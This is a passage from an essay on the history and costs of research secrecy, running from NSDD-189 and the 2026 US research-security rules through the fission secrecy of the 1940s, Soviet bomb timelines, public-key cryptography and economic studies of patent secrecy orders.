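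The panel was willing to exclude people while leaving their access to papers alone because it thought the greatest danger lay in practical know-how. A foreign visitor who works beside a research team for a year can learn how to make a device, while someone who reads the team's published paper often cannot. This knowledge is also hard to pick up from a lecture or a short tour, so the panel did not want universities to keep foreign students out of classrooms or buildings.

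The National Academies called the general strategy "security by accomplishment". They accepted that rivals would learn from American publications, but expected American industry and the military to turn new science into products faster. Their example was the transistor, which companies shared information about freely in the early 1950s, and the United States became the clear leader in electronics. The argument assumes that a country is better than its rival at using new science, as the United States was in 1982. It would be weaker against a rival that could manufacture as quickly.

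### NSDD-189 in 1985 and in 2026

President Reagan adopted much of this reasoning in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) in September 1985. Under the directive, the results of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency must classify the work. The agency may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified work unless a statute allows it.

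This rule is simpler than the Corson panel's because it has no gray areas. An agency worried about a project has to classify it or leave it unrestricted. But the rule covers only fundamental research, and a project may no longer count as fundamental if the university signs a contract that lets the sponsor block publication.

The directive still appears to be in force in 2026. After the attacks of September 2001, the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, confirmed that it would remain in effect. In 2024 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, concluded that the directive's principles were still valid, although China had become a much stronger competitor and academic research was now closer to commercial products. In May 2025 the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) said the directive's framework had "largely persisted".

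Later rules have mostly restricted whom researchers work with rather than what they publish. In January 2021 President Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-33, that led to wider requirements for researchers to disclose foreign ties. According to the Association of American Universities, Congress then went further in its defence act for fiscal year 2025, which barred Pentagon money for universities that do fundamental research with institutions on a list of foreign entities of concern. The act for 2026 extended the limits.

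The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued new rules in March 2026. Michigan State University told its researchers that the number of lists of prohibited entities had grown from four to thirteen and that projects could no longer use equipment from those entities. The Department of War still describes international collaboration as important to fundamental research, and does not consider co-authorship alone enough reason to refuse funding. But it ordered certain universities to audit their foreign collaborations by 31 August and end the problematic ones.

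Civilian agencies are moving in the same direction. In July, Rebecca Keiser, the National Science Foundation's chief of research security, told a House committee that the foundation planned a similar ban on funding collaborations for fiscal year 2027 (Keiser, *Protecting American Innovation*, 2026). She also described a programme that reviews grant proposals for foreseeable national security concerns. It began with quantum information science in 2025 and has since spread to many of the foundation's technology programmes. In August the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) called for automated vetting of proposals and, where appropriate, continuous monitoring of funded projects.

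A physicist with a federal grant can therefore still publish her unclassified results, but she has less freedom to choose her collaborators. The directive's promise covers the conduct of research as well as its publication, so a ban on collaborators is hard to reconcile with its purpose. Such a ban may still comply with the directive's wording, which allows restrictions set by statute, because Congress has passed some of these bans.

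### Why narrow categories widen

The 2026 rules also cover far more research than the Corson panel proposed to restrict. The panel would have excluded foreign nationals only from projects in fields that met all four of its tests. The Pentagon's ban applies to fundamental research that the Pentagon funds in any field, regardless of how fast the field is moving or how close it is to military use.

Manley had seen the same tendency in the atomic programme. Reviewers generally agreed on a central core of secrets. But if a scientist could reach one of those secrets in five steps, none of them sensitive alone, some reviewers wanted to classify several of the steps as well, forming a "buffer area" whose width depended on the reviewer. Others argued that harmless facts collected in one volume were more dangerous than the same facts scattered through many journals. Each argument is reasonable in some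 cases, but together they can justify keeping almost anything secret.

Officials also have more to fear from releasing too much than too little. In *What price security?*, Corson described contract officers who added unnecessary restrictions to grants for basic research to stay out of trouble. He knew no way to stop them except clear policy from the top and better training.

His other example was the Militarily Critical Technologies List, which was supposed to guide export controls. It had grown to 700 pages, all of them secret, so in principle a company could face a heavy fine for breaking a rule it was not allowed to read. The list included techniques that manufacturers used every day. Corson's panel wanted to cut it drastically and build "high walls around narrow areas".

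Defenders of narrow secrecy can answer that categories also shrink. The Commission freed whole areas of research in 1948, and many of the papers withdrawn in San Diego still seemed likely to appear in the published proceedings. Officials will also find it harder to widen a category unnoticed if they have to show that a field meets all four tests and then report every restriction they impose.

They can also argue that wider rules are sometimes justified because the danger has grown. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations* reported that about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 involved collaboration with Chinese entities, more than 700 of them with partners linked to China's defence research and industry. These figures are a good reason to look closely at such partnerships, but they do not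 measure the harm a ban on collaboration is meant to prevent, which is partners learning things they could not have read in the papers.

### Norbert Wiener's refusal

Some scientists have tried to control the use of their work without any law. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had studied how to predict the path of an aircraft so that anti-aircraft guns could hit it. After the war, a researcher at an aircraft company developing guided missiles asked him for a copy of his wartime report. Wiener refused, and in January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter under the title "A Scientist Rebels".

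Wiener wrote that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown giving out scientific information is not necessarily an innocent act. He thought guided missiles would serve only to kill foreign civilians, and he did not want to take part. He said he did not expect to publish future work that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

Wiener wanted to keep his work from weapons makers. A secrecy law would not have done this, because it keeps knowledge from foreigners but leaves it with the government's own weapons makers. Secrecy laws may therefore not protect what matters to a scientist who trusts neither his own government nor a rival one.

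Wiener admitted that the company could get the report elsewhere with some effort, so his refusal was mainly a protest. In *Cybernetics*, published the next year, he concluded that scientists could not suppress the new techniques of automatic control, and that trying to would leave the techniques to the least responsible engineers. The wartime report itself appeared in print in 1949. Wiener's refusal can hardly have delayed missile development, but it did make other scientists debate their responsibility for how their work was used.

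### The voluntary review of cryptography

A more organised scheme began in cryptography after a series of clashes. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes how in 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA) wrote from his home address to an engineering society, warning that papers at its symposium might break the law on arms exports. The agency denied that it was behind the letter, and the symposium went ahead. In 1978 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, had tried to patent. It gave no reasons and did not tell him how to appeal, but it withdrew the order after a public outcry.

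In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's top lawyer. They rejected compulsory review of all cryptography papers, partly because they had no clearances and could not judge the need for secrecy. They also thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme.

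In 1981 the Public Cryptography Study Group recommended a system in which authors could send cryptography papers to the NSA at the same time as they sent them to a journal. The agency would suggest changes and, as far as it could, explain them. An author who disagreed could ask for a second opinion from a committee of five. The head of the NSA would choose two of its members, and the President's science adviser would choose the other three. Authors would not have to submit their papers or accept the advice.

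Davida, a member of the group, voted against the plan. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working codes. He also feared that a voluntary system would be the first step towards a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about only two, and it reached an agreement with the authors in both cases. That is a good record for the scheme's first year or so, but it excludes researchers who did not take part, and Corson believed that some of them had declined to cooperate. The NSA also feared a "blockbuster" paper that would report a radical breakthrough and reach print before the agency could react, and it expected this risk to grow as more people entered the field.

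Wallerstein thought cryptography was unusually well suited to voluntary review. Only a few dozen people worked in the field, most of them knew each other, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also understood the subject well enough to judge the papers. Few other fields were like this, and the National Academies concluded that voluntary review was unlikely to work elsewhere.

Voluntary restraint did not hold in cryptography either. In 1989 Xerox showed the NSA a paper on new encryption methods by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher. The agency asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. But one of the paper's reviewers had given a copy to John Gilmore, a computer programmer, who posted it on the internet. By the 1990s people who wanted to publish encryption software were taking the government to court.

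### Asilomar

Biologists tried a different kind of restraint when they learned to join DNA from different species. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting DNA from viruses that cause cancer in animals. The group feared that a modified microbe might escape from a laboratory and spread.

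About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They agreed that most of the work could resume if researchers matched their precautions to the estimated risk. They would use more secure laboratories for riskier experiments, along with weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They agreed to put off a few experiments that still seemed too dangerous.

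Asilomar is a common example of successful self-restraint, and as far as anyone knows scientists widely observed the pause. But the pause only required them to delay experiments, and anyone who did the work safely could publish the results. It is therefore better evidence that scientists will accept safety rules than that they will keep secrets. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda. Around that time the Soviet Union, which had sent scientists to the meeting, was starting a secret programme to make more dangerous pathogens with the new methods.

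In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned the voluntary agreement into guidelines for the laboratories it paid for. The next year researchers in San Francisco cloned a gene for insulin with a piece of DNA that the agency had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with approved material. Private companies did not have to follow the guidelines, although many said they would. The agency relaxed its rules as experience suggested that the original fears were exaggerated. Relaxing them would probably have been harder if Congress had written them into law.

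### When someone refuses

A voluntary plan for secrecy can fail if one person refuses. Gilmore, for example, needed only one copy of Merkle's paper. Safety rules are less vulnerable to a single refusal. A laboratory that ignores them creates its own danger, but the precautions in every other laboratory still reduce the total risk.

Defenders of voluntary schemes reply that a national law also has gaps, since no American statute could have bound the Soviet biologists. They add that authors who trust a reviewer may show that reviewer work they would hide from a censor. MIT, for instance, already routinely sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. But when the National Science Foundation tried to make a review of up to sixty days a condition of a grant, MIT objected and negotiated different terms.

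Funders and employers can also put pressure on people who would otherwise refuse. The National Institutes of Health could withdraw grants, and Xerox, which did a lot of business with the government, had good reason to do what the NSA asked. This pressure makes voluntary schemes more effective but leaves people less free to refuse. The cryptographers knew that the government could still use secrecy orders and export controls.

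## Does secrecy delay a rival?

Secrecy laws and voluntary schemes both rest on the assumption that a rival who cannot read a result will lose time finding it. If the rival loses little time, then by the formula *h·d* − *c·t* even a restriction with minor drawbacks can do more harm than good. The delay is hard to measure. Although historians can usually establish when a rival reached a result, they have to estimate when it would have done so with access to a published paper. That estimate depends on what else was slowing the rival down.

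### Szilard and Joliot

The best case for secrecy is the attempt by physicists to keep fission research from Nazi Germany. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructs it from letters and interviews. By 1935 Leo Szilard was proposing that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. When he raised secrecy with Enrico Fermi at Columbia in January 1939, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought they should assume the worst.

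Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris on 2 February, saying that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on anything. No cable came for weeks, and Fermi wrote to Joliot without mentioning secrecy. Joliot's group assumed that Szilard had given up, and in March it reported in *Nature* that a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing.

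The number of neutrons released by each fission was still unpublished, and a chain reaction is possible only if that number is high enough. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with the plan to delay printing. The French called it very reasonable but too late, because an American press release had already described neutrons from uranium. Szilard replied that the release concerned a different and harmless effect, but Joliot answered that he would publish.

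Frédéric Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle, and his group needed credit for its results to win money for work on nuclear power. The French also doubted that every laboratory would keep a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. Even if every laboratory did, copies of the withheld papers passed around four countries would probably reach Germany.

On 22 April, *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and begin experiments. In Germany, one group of scientists wrote to the education ministry and another to the War Office. Weart thinks the paper may have helped start Soviet work as well.

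Scientists read the paper and then went to their governments, which is good evidence that publishing can speed up a rival. It is harder to say how much time Joliot could have gained by waiting. Weart notes that only Columbia was doing a similar experiment at the time, which suggests that waiting would have caused a real delay. But fission was a German discovery, and newspapers were already writing about chain reactions. A delay of some months seems plausible.

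### The withheld graphite measurement

American journals still published openly after war broke out in Europe, so Szilard began by withholding his own work. In February 1940 he asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his paper on reactor design. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were heavy water, which was very scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon that industry already made in bulk. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbed very few.

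When Szilard asked Fermi to keep the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper. But he complied after George Pegram, the senior physicist overseeing the group, also asked him not to publish. In May Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step of that process without seeing its connection to fission. Protests over their paper helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up the voluntary review that soon covered American fission research. His committee cleared harmless papers for publication and circulated the others to a small group.

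In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured neutron absorption in the best German industrial graphite and concluded that it would not work in a reactor. The German project turned to heavy water and never got enough. Weart argues that publishing Fermi's figure for graphite could have led the Germans to a different approach, and might conceivably have changed the course of the war. If he is right, withholding the figure delayed the German project by years.

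Park, Herzele and Koeth dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024). They recalculated the wartime measurements and translated the German reports. The table gives the neutron absorption of pure carbon in millibarns, where a lower figure means a better moderator.

| Source | Absorption (millibarns) |
|---|---|
| Heisenberg's prediction, 1939 | 3.0 |
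| Anderson and Fermi, 1940 (withheld) | 3.0 |
| Bothe and Jensen, 1941 | 7.5 |
| American repeat measurement, 1942 | 4.9 |
| Modern value for these conditions | 3.2 |

A German colleague had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8, so Bothe's result left almost no margin. Anyone who had seen Fermi's figure would have suspected that Bothe's was too high. But the Germans found the reason without Fermi's help in April 1941, when Wilhelm Hanle reported that the graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. In its review of February 1942, the German army acknowledged the impurity but still rejected graphite, because it considered purer carbon practically impossible to make.

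Park and colleagues think this decision was rational. American success depended on an unusually pure coke from a Pennsylvania oil company and on the highest priority in war production, while Germany was short of coke even for making steel. They also find that Fermi's accurate 1940 figure was almost certainly luck. In January 1941, Fermi and Bothe burned graphite samples within two weeks of each other to measure the impurities, and both missed more than half of what they expected to find.

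Their evidence is strong for 1942, when the army made its decision, but less conclusive for the summer of 1940. If German physicists had read Fermi's figure then, they might have started looking for purer graphite almost a year before Hanle's report, although they would still have lacked the coke. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. That is a reasonable judgement of his decision, since he could not have known about the coke.

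### A result the Germans may have missed

The German government never tried very hard to build a bomb. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, cites an estimate that the whole German project involved about 1,000 people. When the armaments minister asked Heisenberg in 1942 what he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum. The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?* reports Alex Wellerstein's view that Germany and Japan did not think anyone could build one during the war.

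Secrecy contributed to the lack of German effort only if it helped to keep the Germans sceptical. Some evidence suggests it did. In 1940 Frisch and Peierls, working in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only kilograms of highly enriched uranium, when most physicists had assumed it would need tons. A British government committee, code-named MAUD, confirmed this in July 1941. Holloway points out that its report reached the United States officially and the Soviet Union through a spy, but did not reach Germany. At Farm Hall in 1945 Heisenberg was at first very unclear about how much material a bomb needed.

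The small critical mass of uranium-235 may be a better example for defenders of secrecy than the graphite figure, because the result was surprising and few people knew it. The example is still disputed, since the German army's 1942 review contained a rough estimate of the critical mass in kilograms. Some historians think the Germans understood the physics well enough but saw that they could not finish a bomb in time.

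### What Georgy Flerov noticed

Secrecy also revealed the American project to a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. During the war he looked through American journals and found no new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to start its own.

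Peierls, in a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, doubted that the letter alone would have been enough. Soviet intelligence had received the MAUD report in October 1941, almost certainly from the British official John Cairncross. Nothing happened at first, because the German army was approaching Moscow and Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Reports of German work on a bomb then arrived by another route. In September 1942 Stalin ordered a small project to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible.

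Flerov's letter was therefore only one of several warnings, and it probably advanced the Soviet programme little, if at all. But it shows a weakness of complete silence, because the physicists had hidden their results so thoroughly that an attentive reader could infer the most important fact, that the Americans were taking a bomb seriously. Breit's committee had let harmless papers through, which should have made the gap in publications less obvious, but by 1942 most of the leading authors were working on the bomb project.

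Openness also helped Soviet physicists. Before his work with Frisch, Peierls had published a paper on calculating how much material would sustain a chain reaction, though he had wondered whether he should. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton used the paper in Leningrad and, according to Holloway, stressed its importance to them. In 1941 they too arrived at an estimate in kilograms. The German invasion stopped their work before they could publish it or do much with it, so the paper saved them effort but had no visible effect on the date of the Soviet bomb.

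### The Soviet bomb of 1949

In 1945 American predictions of how long other nations would need to build an atomic bomb varied widely. The Denver conference expected three to five years, and Vannevar Bush and James Conant had suggested three or four in a memorandum the year before. General Groves thought the Soviet Union might need as many as twenty. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949.

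Groves was counting on American control of raw materials as well as on secrecy. According to Holloway, Groves claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. He was right that uranium would be the main difficulty. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough. A Soviet search team sent to Germany in May 1945 had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide, and Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, said this saved a year on the first reactor. By 1951 the programme employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or looking for uranium.

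Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had gone to Los Alamos with the British team, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Khariton's group could not be sure that the description was reliable, so they checked everything themselves. Kurchatov had seen the earlier intelligence from Britain, but his superiors did not let him share it with other scientists. Soviet secrecy thus reduced the value of the stolen American and British secrets.

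Even a complete set of American details would have left Soviet engineers with much to do. The historian Michael Gordin, whom Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues quote, found that ordinary materials such as solder and epoxy differed between the two countries, so Soviet engineers had to measure the properties of their own materials.

The Soviets also had the Smyth Report, which appeared in Russian in 1946. Peierls thought that the report and the stolen information helped them choose between approaches. Jeremy Bernstein, a physicist who once worked at Los Alamos, wrote in Inference (2021) that the report mainly revealed how hard it was to produce the materials for a bomb. That could discourage a poor country, but a government that had already decided to pay could learn from the report which large plants the Americans had found worth building.

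Wellerstein told D'Agostino that the Soviet scientists used Fuchs's data to coordinate their research, to check their own results and as a goal, rather than as a blueprint. This can still save time, because a team that knows the answer spends less effort on dead ends. In his 1994 history, *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. On that estimate, spying saved two or three years.

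A delay of two or three years would have been valuable in the early Cold War, but a law against publishing could not have secured it. Fuchs had official access and was already breaking the law. Most of the help the Soviets got from publications came from the Smyth Report, which the government had chosen to release, and nobody has shown how much time it saved them.

The hydrogen bomb is a rough comparison, because this time Soviet scientists had little useful intelligence. Fuchs had reported on one meeting about the weapon before he left Los Alamos, but the ideas he passed on were misleading. Holloway found no evidence of later leaks.

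| Milestone | United States | Soviet Union | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experimental reactor | December 1942 | December 1946 | 4 years |
| First atomic bomb test | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years |
| First test of the type of hydrogen bomb that became standard | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years |

The gap was shorter for the weapon whose secrets were kept, which suggests that industrial and scientific capacity affected the length of the delay more than stolen information did. It does not prove that secrets are worthless, because by the 1950s the Soviet Union had the factories, laboratories and experienced teams that it had lacked in 1945, and its scientists knew that the Americans had succeeded.

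Stalin had known of the American project for years, but according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, he made the bomb an urgent industrial priority only after Hiroshima. He set up a special committee to direct the work on 20 August 1945.

### The "Nth Country" experiment

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, tested how far a team could get without secret information. It asked a few physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive from published sources. Livermore called the project the Nth Country experiment, after the unknown next country to build a bomb. When the physicists needed an experiment, they described it on paper and the laboratory's staff told them the likely result. They finished in 1967, after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory judged their design credible.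 Most of the details are still secret.

The experiment suggests that by the mid-1960s secrecy about design would not have delayed a competent team for long. But the physicists were working after twenty years of declassification, had trained at good American universities, and quickly received answers about experiments that a real country would have had to carry out. They also never had to build anything or obtain nuclear material.

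Training mattered a great deal. In the 1970s John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, became famous for designing an atomic bomb from public documents. Bernstein recalls that Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, dismissed the design as worthless. Bernstein believes the necessary information has long been in circulation and the nuclear material is much harder to get.

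A simple model shows when a hidden fact will hold up a project. Suppose that a rival needs *f* months to find the fact for itself and *m* months to acquire the materials, equipment and skill to use it. If the rival can do both at once, then:

delay = *f* − *m*, or zero if *m* is larger

Hiding a fact delays a rival only if finding it takes longer than the other work the rival can do in the meantime. If, for example, the fact takes 30 months to find, a project that needs 48 months to obtain its uranium loses no time, while one that needs only 2 months of preparation loses 28 months. But a rival that will not start until it knows the fact loses the full 30 months in either case. This is why evidence that a chain reaction was possible could matter more in 1939 than many of the details that officials later guarded. Real projects often fall between these cases, because a hidden fact may determine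 which materials the rival has to collect, as carbon's absorption of neutrons did.

### Public-key cryptography

Cryptography needs little besides mathematics and computers, so *m* is close to zero. In traditional systems, two people have to share a secret key before they can exchange coded messages. Public-key cryptography removes this step. Anyone can encode a message with the recipient's published key, but only the recipient has the private key that decodes it.

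James Ellis of GCHQ, the British code-breaking agency, showed in a secret paper of January 1970 that two people could in principle exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method, which relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. The next year another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, worked out a related way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. GCHQ made little use of these ideas, partly because computers were then too slow.

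Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford knew nothing of this work. In 1976 they published the general idea together with a method much like Williamson's. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised essentially the same method as Cocks. GCHQ did not disclose until December 1997 that its researchers had been first.

The interval between the secret and open inventions was about six years for the general idea, less than four for Cocks's method and two for Williamson's. These dates are more precise than anything known about the German project, but the intervals may be longer than a determined search would have taken, because few outsiders were looking in 1970. Interest grew as businesses began to use computer networks, and by 1974 Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, was independently working on a related idea. The dates also do not show whether or when a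 foreign intelligence service found the methods, since it would have kept them secret too.

After 1976 GCHQ could no longer keep the idea secret by staying silent, but it stayed silent for another 21 years. Bernstein describes a similar case in fusion research. The physicist Keith Brueckner, working with a private company, applied in 1969 for patents on ideas for laser fusion. Officials told him that his work was classified, because government scientists had already found the same ideas in secret.

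### Tacit knowledge

Written information may be of little use to people who lack the skill to apply it. Skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down is called tacit knowledge. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers. The designers described a judgement that newcomers acquire over years of work beside experienced colleagues, and that calculations and manuals could not replace. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, much of this skill would disappear, and a later generation would have to reinvent part of it.

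They also pointed out that later countries generally took at least as long as the Manhattan Project, even though they knew that a bomb could work. Britain, for example, needed more than five years from its decision in January 1947 to its first test in October 1952, although several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and Fuchs helped its programme until his arrest in 1950. Tacit knowledge can explain only part of this, because Britain was also short of money and had to build its own plants.

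When a skill is scarce, more of it can cross a border through people than through papers. Bernstein gives the example of Gernot Zippe, an Austrian scientist whom Soviet forces captured at the end of the Second World War. They put him to work on centrifuges for separating uranium, a subject he knew nothing about, and he designed one far more efficient than the machine the Americans had tried during the war. After his release in 1956, he took his knowledge to the West. The Corson panel worried more about long laboratory visits than about journals because of this kind of transfer.

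Opponents of restriction can argue that publishing a paper is less dangerous than it looks, because most readers lack the tacit knowledge needed to use it. For the same reason, restricting the paper protects less than it seems to. A defender of restriction who expects a long delay therefore has to show that someone is able to use the paper but unlikely to find the result independently.

Some teams have the equipment and most of the skill but are stuck on one step. A technical paper is most useful to them. A complete beginner gains little from it, and a leading laboratory may soon find the result itself. Officials can rarely tell how many teams are stuck in this way.

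Some technologies need hardly any tacit knowledge. Wellerstein's example is a computer virus, whose code is the finished product. Anyone who obtains the code can run it, so withholding it makes a large difference until someone else writes an equivalent. Withholding a trained AI model's parameters has broadly the same effect, until another developer releases an equally capable model. Manufacturers can also build skills into instruments and software, so a paper that most readers lacked the skill to misuse when it appeared may become easier to misuse later.

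### When to expect a long delay

Secrecy lasts longest when few teams can find the result. Suppose that one team would need twelve years on average to make a discovery, and that success depends largely on luck. If six such teams work independently, the first will succeed after about two years on average. Ridenour's pairs of discoveries came from fields with several capable groups. In early 1939 only two laboratories were counting the neutrons from fission, so an agreement between them might have worked for a while.

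A surprising result, such as the Frisch–Peierls calculation or Ellis's idea, also stays hidden longer, because other people are not looking for it. But it stops being surprising once somebody demonstrates it in public or, as Flerov found, once everyone who works on the subject stops publishing.

Secrecy can delay a rival considerably if a result is hard to discover, as when a measurement takes tons of graphite or years of practice, because the rival has to repeat the work. If the result is easy to discover and only its use is expensive, the rival will be slow whether or not anyone publishes. For the bomb, much of the expense was in obtaining and processing uranium, which is why Wellerstein prefers physical constraints on weapons programmes to restricting information. He doubts that nuclear secrecy does much more than "slow things down a little bit". An official who watched the Soviet Union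 take four years to build a bomb could easily have attributed to secrecy laws a delay that came from mining uranium.

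## What secrecy costs research

A restriction that delays a rival may still do more harm than good if it slows research at home. That harm is *c* in the formula *h·d* − *c·t*. The scientists of the 1940s argued about it from experience. Szilard guessed that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, and Gellhorn had interviews but no statistics. Economists have since used records of patents and scientific papers to estimate some of the losses.

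Secrecy prevents researchers from building on results they have never seen. Researchers may also leave or avoid a field in which they cannot publish or profit from their work. Mistakes may go uncorrected for longer, though this harm is the hardest to measure. Of the studies below, only the two on patent secrecy orders deal with secrecy imposed by law. The others concern the break in scientific contact during and after the First World War, a company's patent licences, and security rules for laboratories, all of which cut researchers off from something they needed.

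### Inventions that others could not build on

In July 1940 Congress gave the Patent Office the power to order inventions secret. By the end of the war the office had issued secrecy orders for about 11,200 applications, roughly one in 25. The government lifted nearly all these orders at once on 30 November 1945. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this sudden release to study how the orders had affected later invention.

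Gross compared patents kept secret for a long time with those kept secret briefly. Comparing secret patents with open ones would have been misleading, because officials had picked out the important inventions for secrecy. Later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as a typical patent from the same year and technical class. The length of secrecy depended on when someone applied. An applicant in 1940 might wait five years for release, while one in 1945 waited only a few months. Gross had records of 6,353 secret patents that the patent office eventually granted. As a check, he used 13,131 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open.

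Patent examiners supplied most of the citations in this period, so a citation shows that a later invention was close to an earlier one, but not that the later inventor had read about the earlier invention.

Long secrecy reduced citations, at least for applicants who had no wartime research contract with the government. Their secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely than comparable open patents ever to be cited, while those from 1945 were about 6 points more likely, as expected for inventions that officials chose for their importance. Gross found no such pattern among patents that officials considered for secrecy but left open.

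The main weakness is that the Patent Office printed citations only from February 1947, so the citation data miss most inventions that built on these patents during the war. Gross repeated the test with new technical words in patent titles, which he could follow through the whole period, and got similar results.

*Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) compares secrecy with publication by studying peacetime secrecy orders. The study used 2,542 American patents, filed between 1982 and 2000, whose secrecy orders the government later lifted. Because nobody could cite these patents while they were secret, the study examined the older patents on which the secret inventions had built.

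Suppose two radar patents from 1980 have each been cited three times by 1986. That year, a new invention builds on each of them, but officials order one of the new inventions kept secret and allow the other to be published. If publication helps later inventors, the 1980 patent with the published successor should then attract more citations than the other 1980 patent.

De Rassenfosse and his co-authors matched older patents in this way by technical class, year, earlier citations and whether the owner was American. They concentrated on secrecy orders that lasted more than three years, which left 505 older patents with a secret successor and 1,244 with an open one. While the order was in force, the patents in the first group received 1.35 fewer citations each, a fall of 41 per cent against an average of 3.31. The fall was 29 per cent in a statistical model designed for counts. When they counted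 later patents with similar wording instead of citations, the fall was about a quarter.

The study also found no effect from secrecy orders that lasted less than a year. This is reassuring, because these orders hid nothing that would otherwise have been public. The Patent Office did not publish patents before granting them, and granting one usually took more than a year.

The matched patents may still differ in ways the records do not show. For instance, research that is becoming more military may attract both a secrecy order and less civilian interest. Some later inventions may also be missing from the records because they were secret too, or because defence companies had stopped applying for patents. But citations from companies without Defense Department contracts fell even more than citations from contractors, which suggests a real loss of invention. A secrecy order also delays the patent,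 so the estimate combines the effects of hiding the invention and leaving the inventor without legal protection.

Both studies found that the loss outlasted the secrecy. De Rassenfosse and colleagues measured a shortfall of 1.35 citations when the order ended and 2.48 five years later, so nearly half of the later shortfall built up after the order ended. Gross found a gap among patents filed three or four years after the secret one, but the gap then faded. The formula *h·d* − *c·t* counts losses only while the restriction lasts. A better version would also subtract an amount for inventions that come late or never. Part of this loss is only to the field, though, since some of the inventors presumably worked on something else.

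### Losing touch with the best research

The First World War, rather than any secrecy law, caused a much larger break in communication. From 1914, scientists in Germany and Austria-Hungary lost contact with those in Britain and France, and later the United States. Foreign journals arrived very late, and international conferences stopped or admitted only one side. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, traced the effects using 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930 and worldwide lists of university scientists.

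The share of citations that went to recent enemy research fell by about 85 per cent. Scientists still cited the enemy's pre-war papers about as readily as before, so most of them were probably unaware of the newer work rather than unwilling to cite it.

The economists then compared fields that had relied on the other side's best research, such as American biochemistry, with fields that had relied on research at home, such as American biology. After 1914 the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists'. Scientists in the more dependent fields also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

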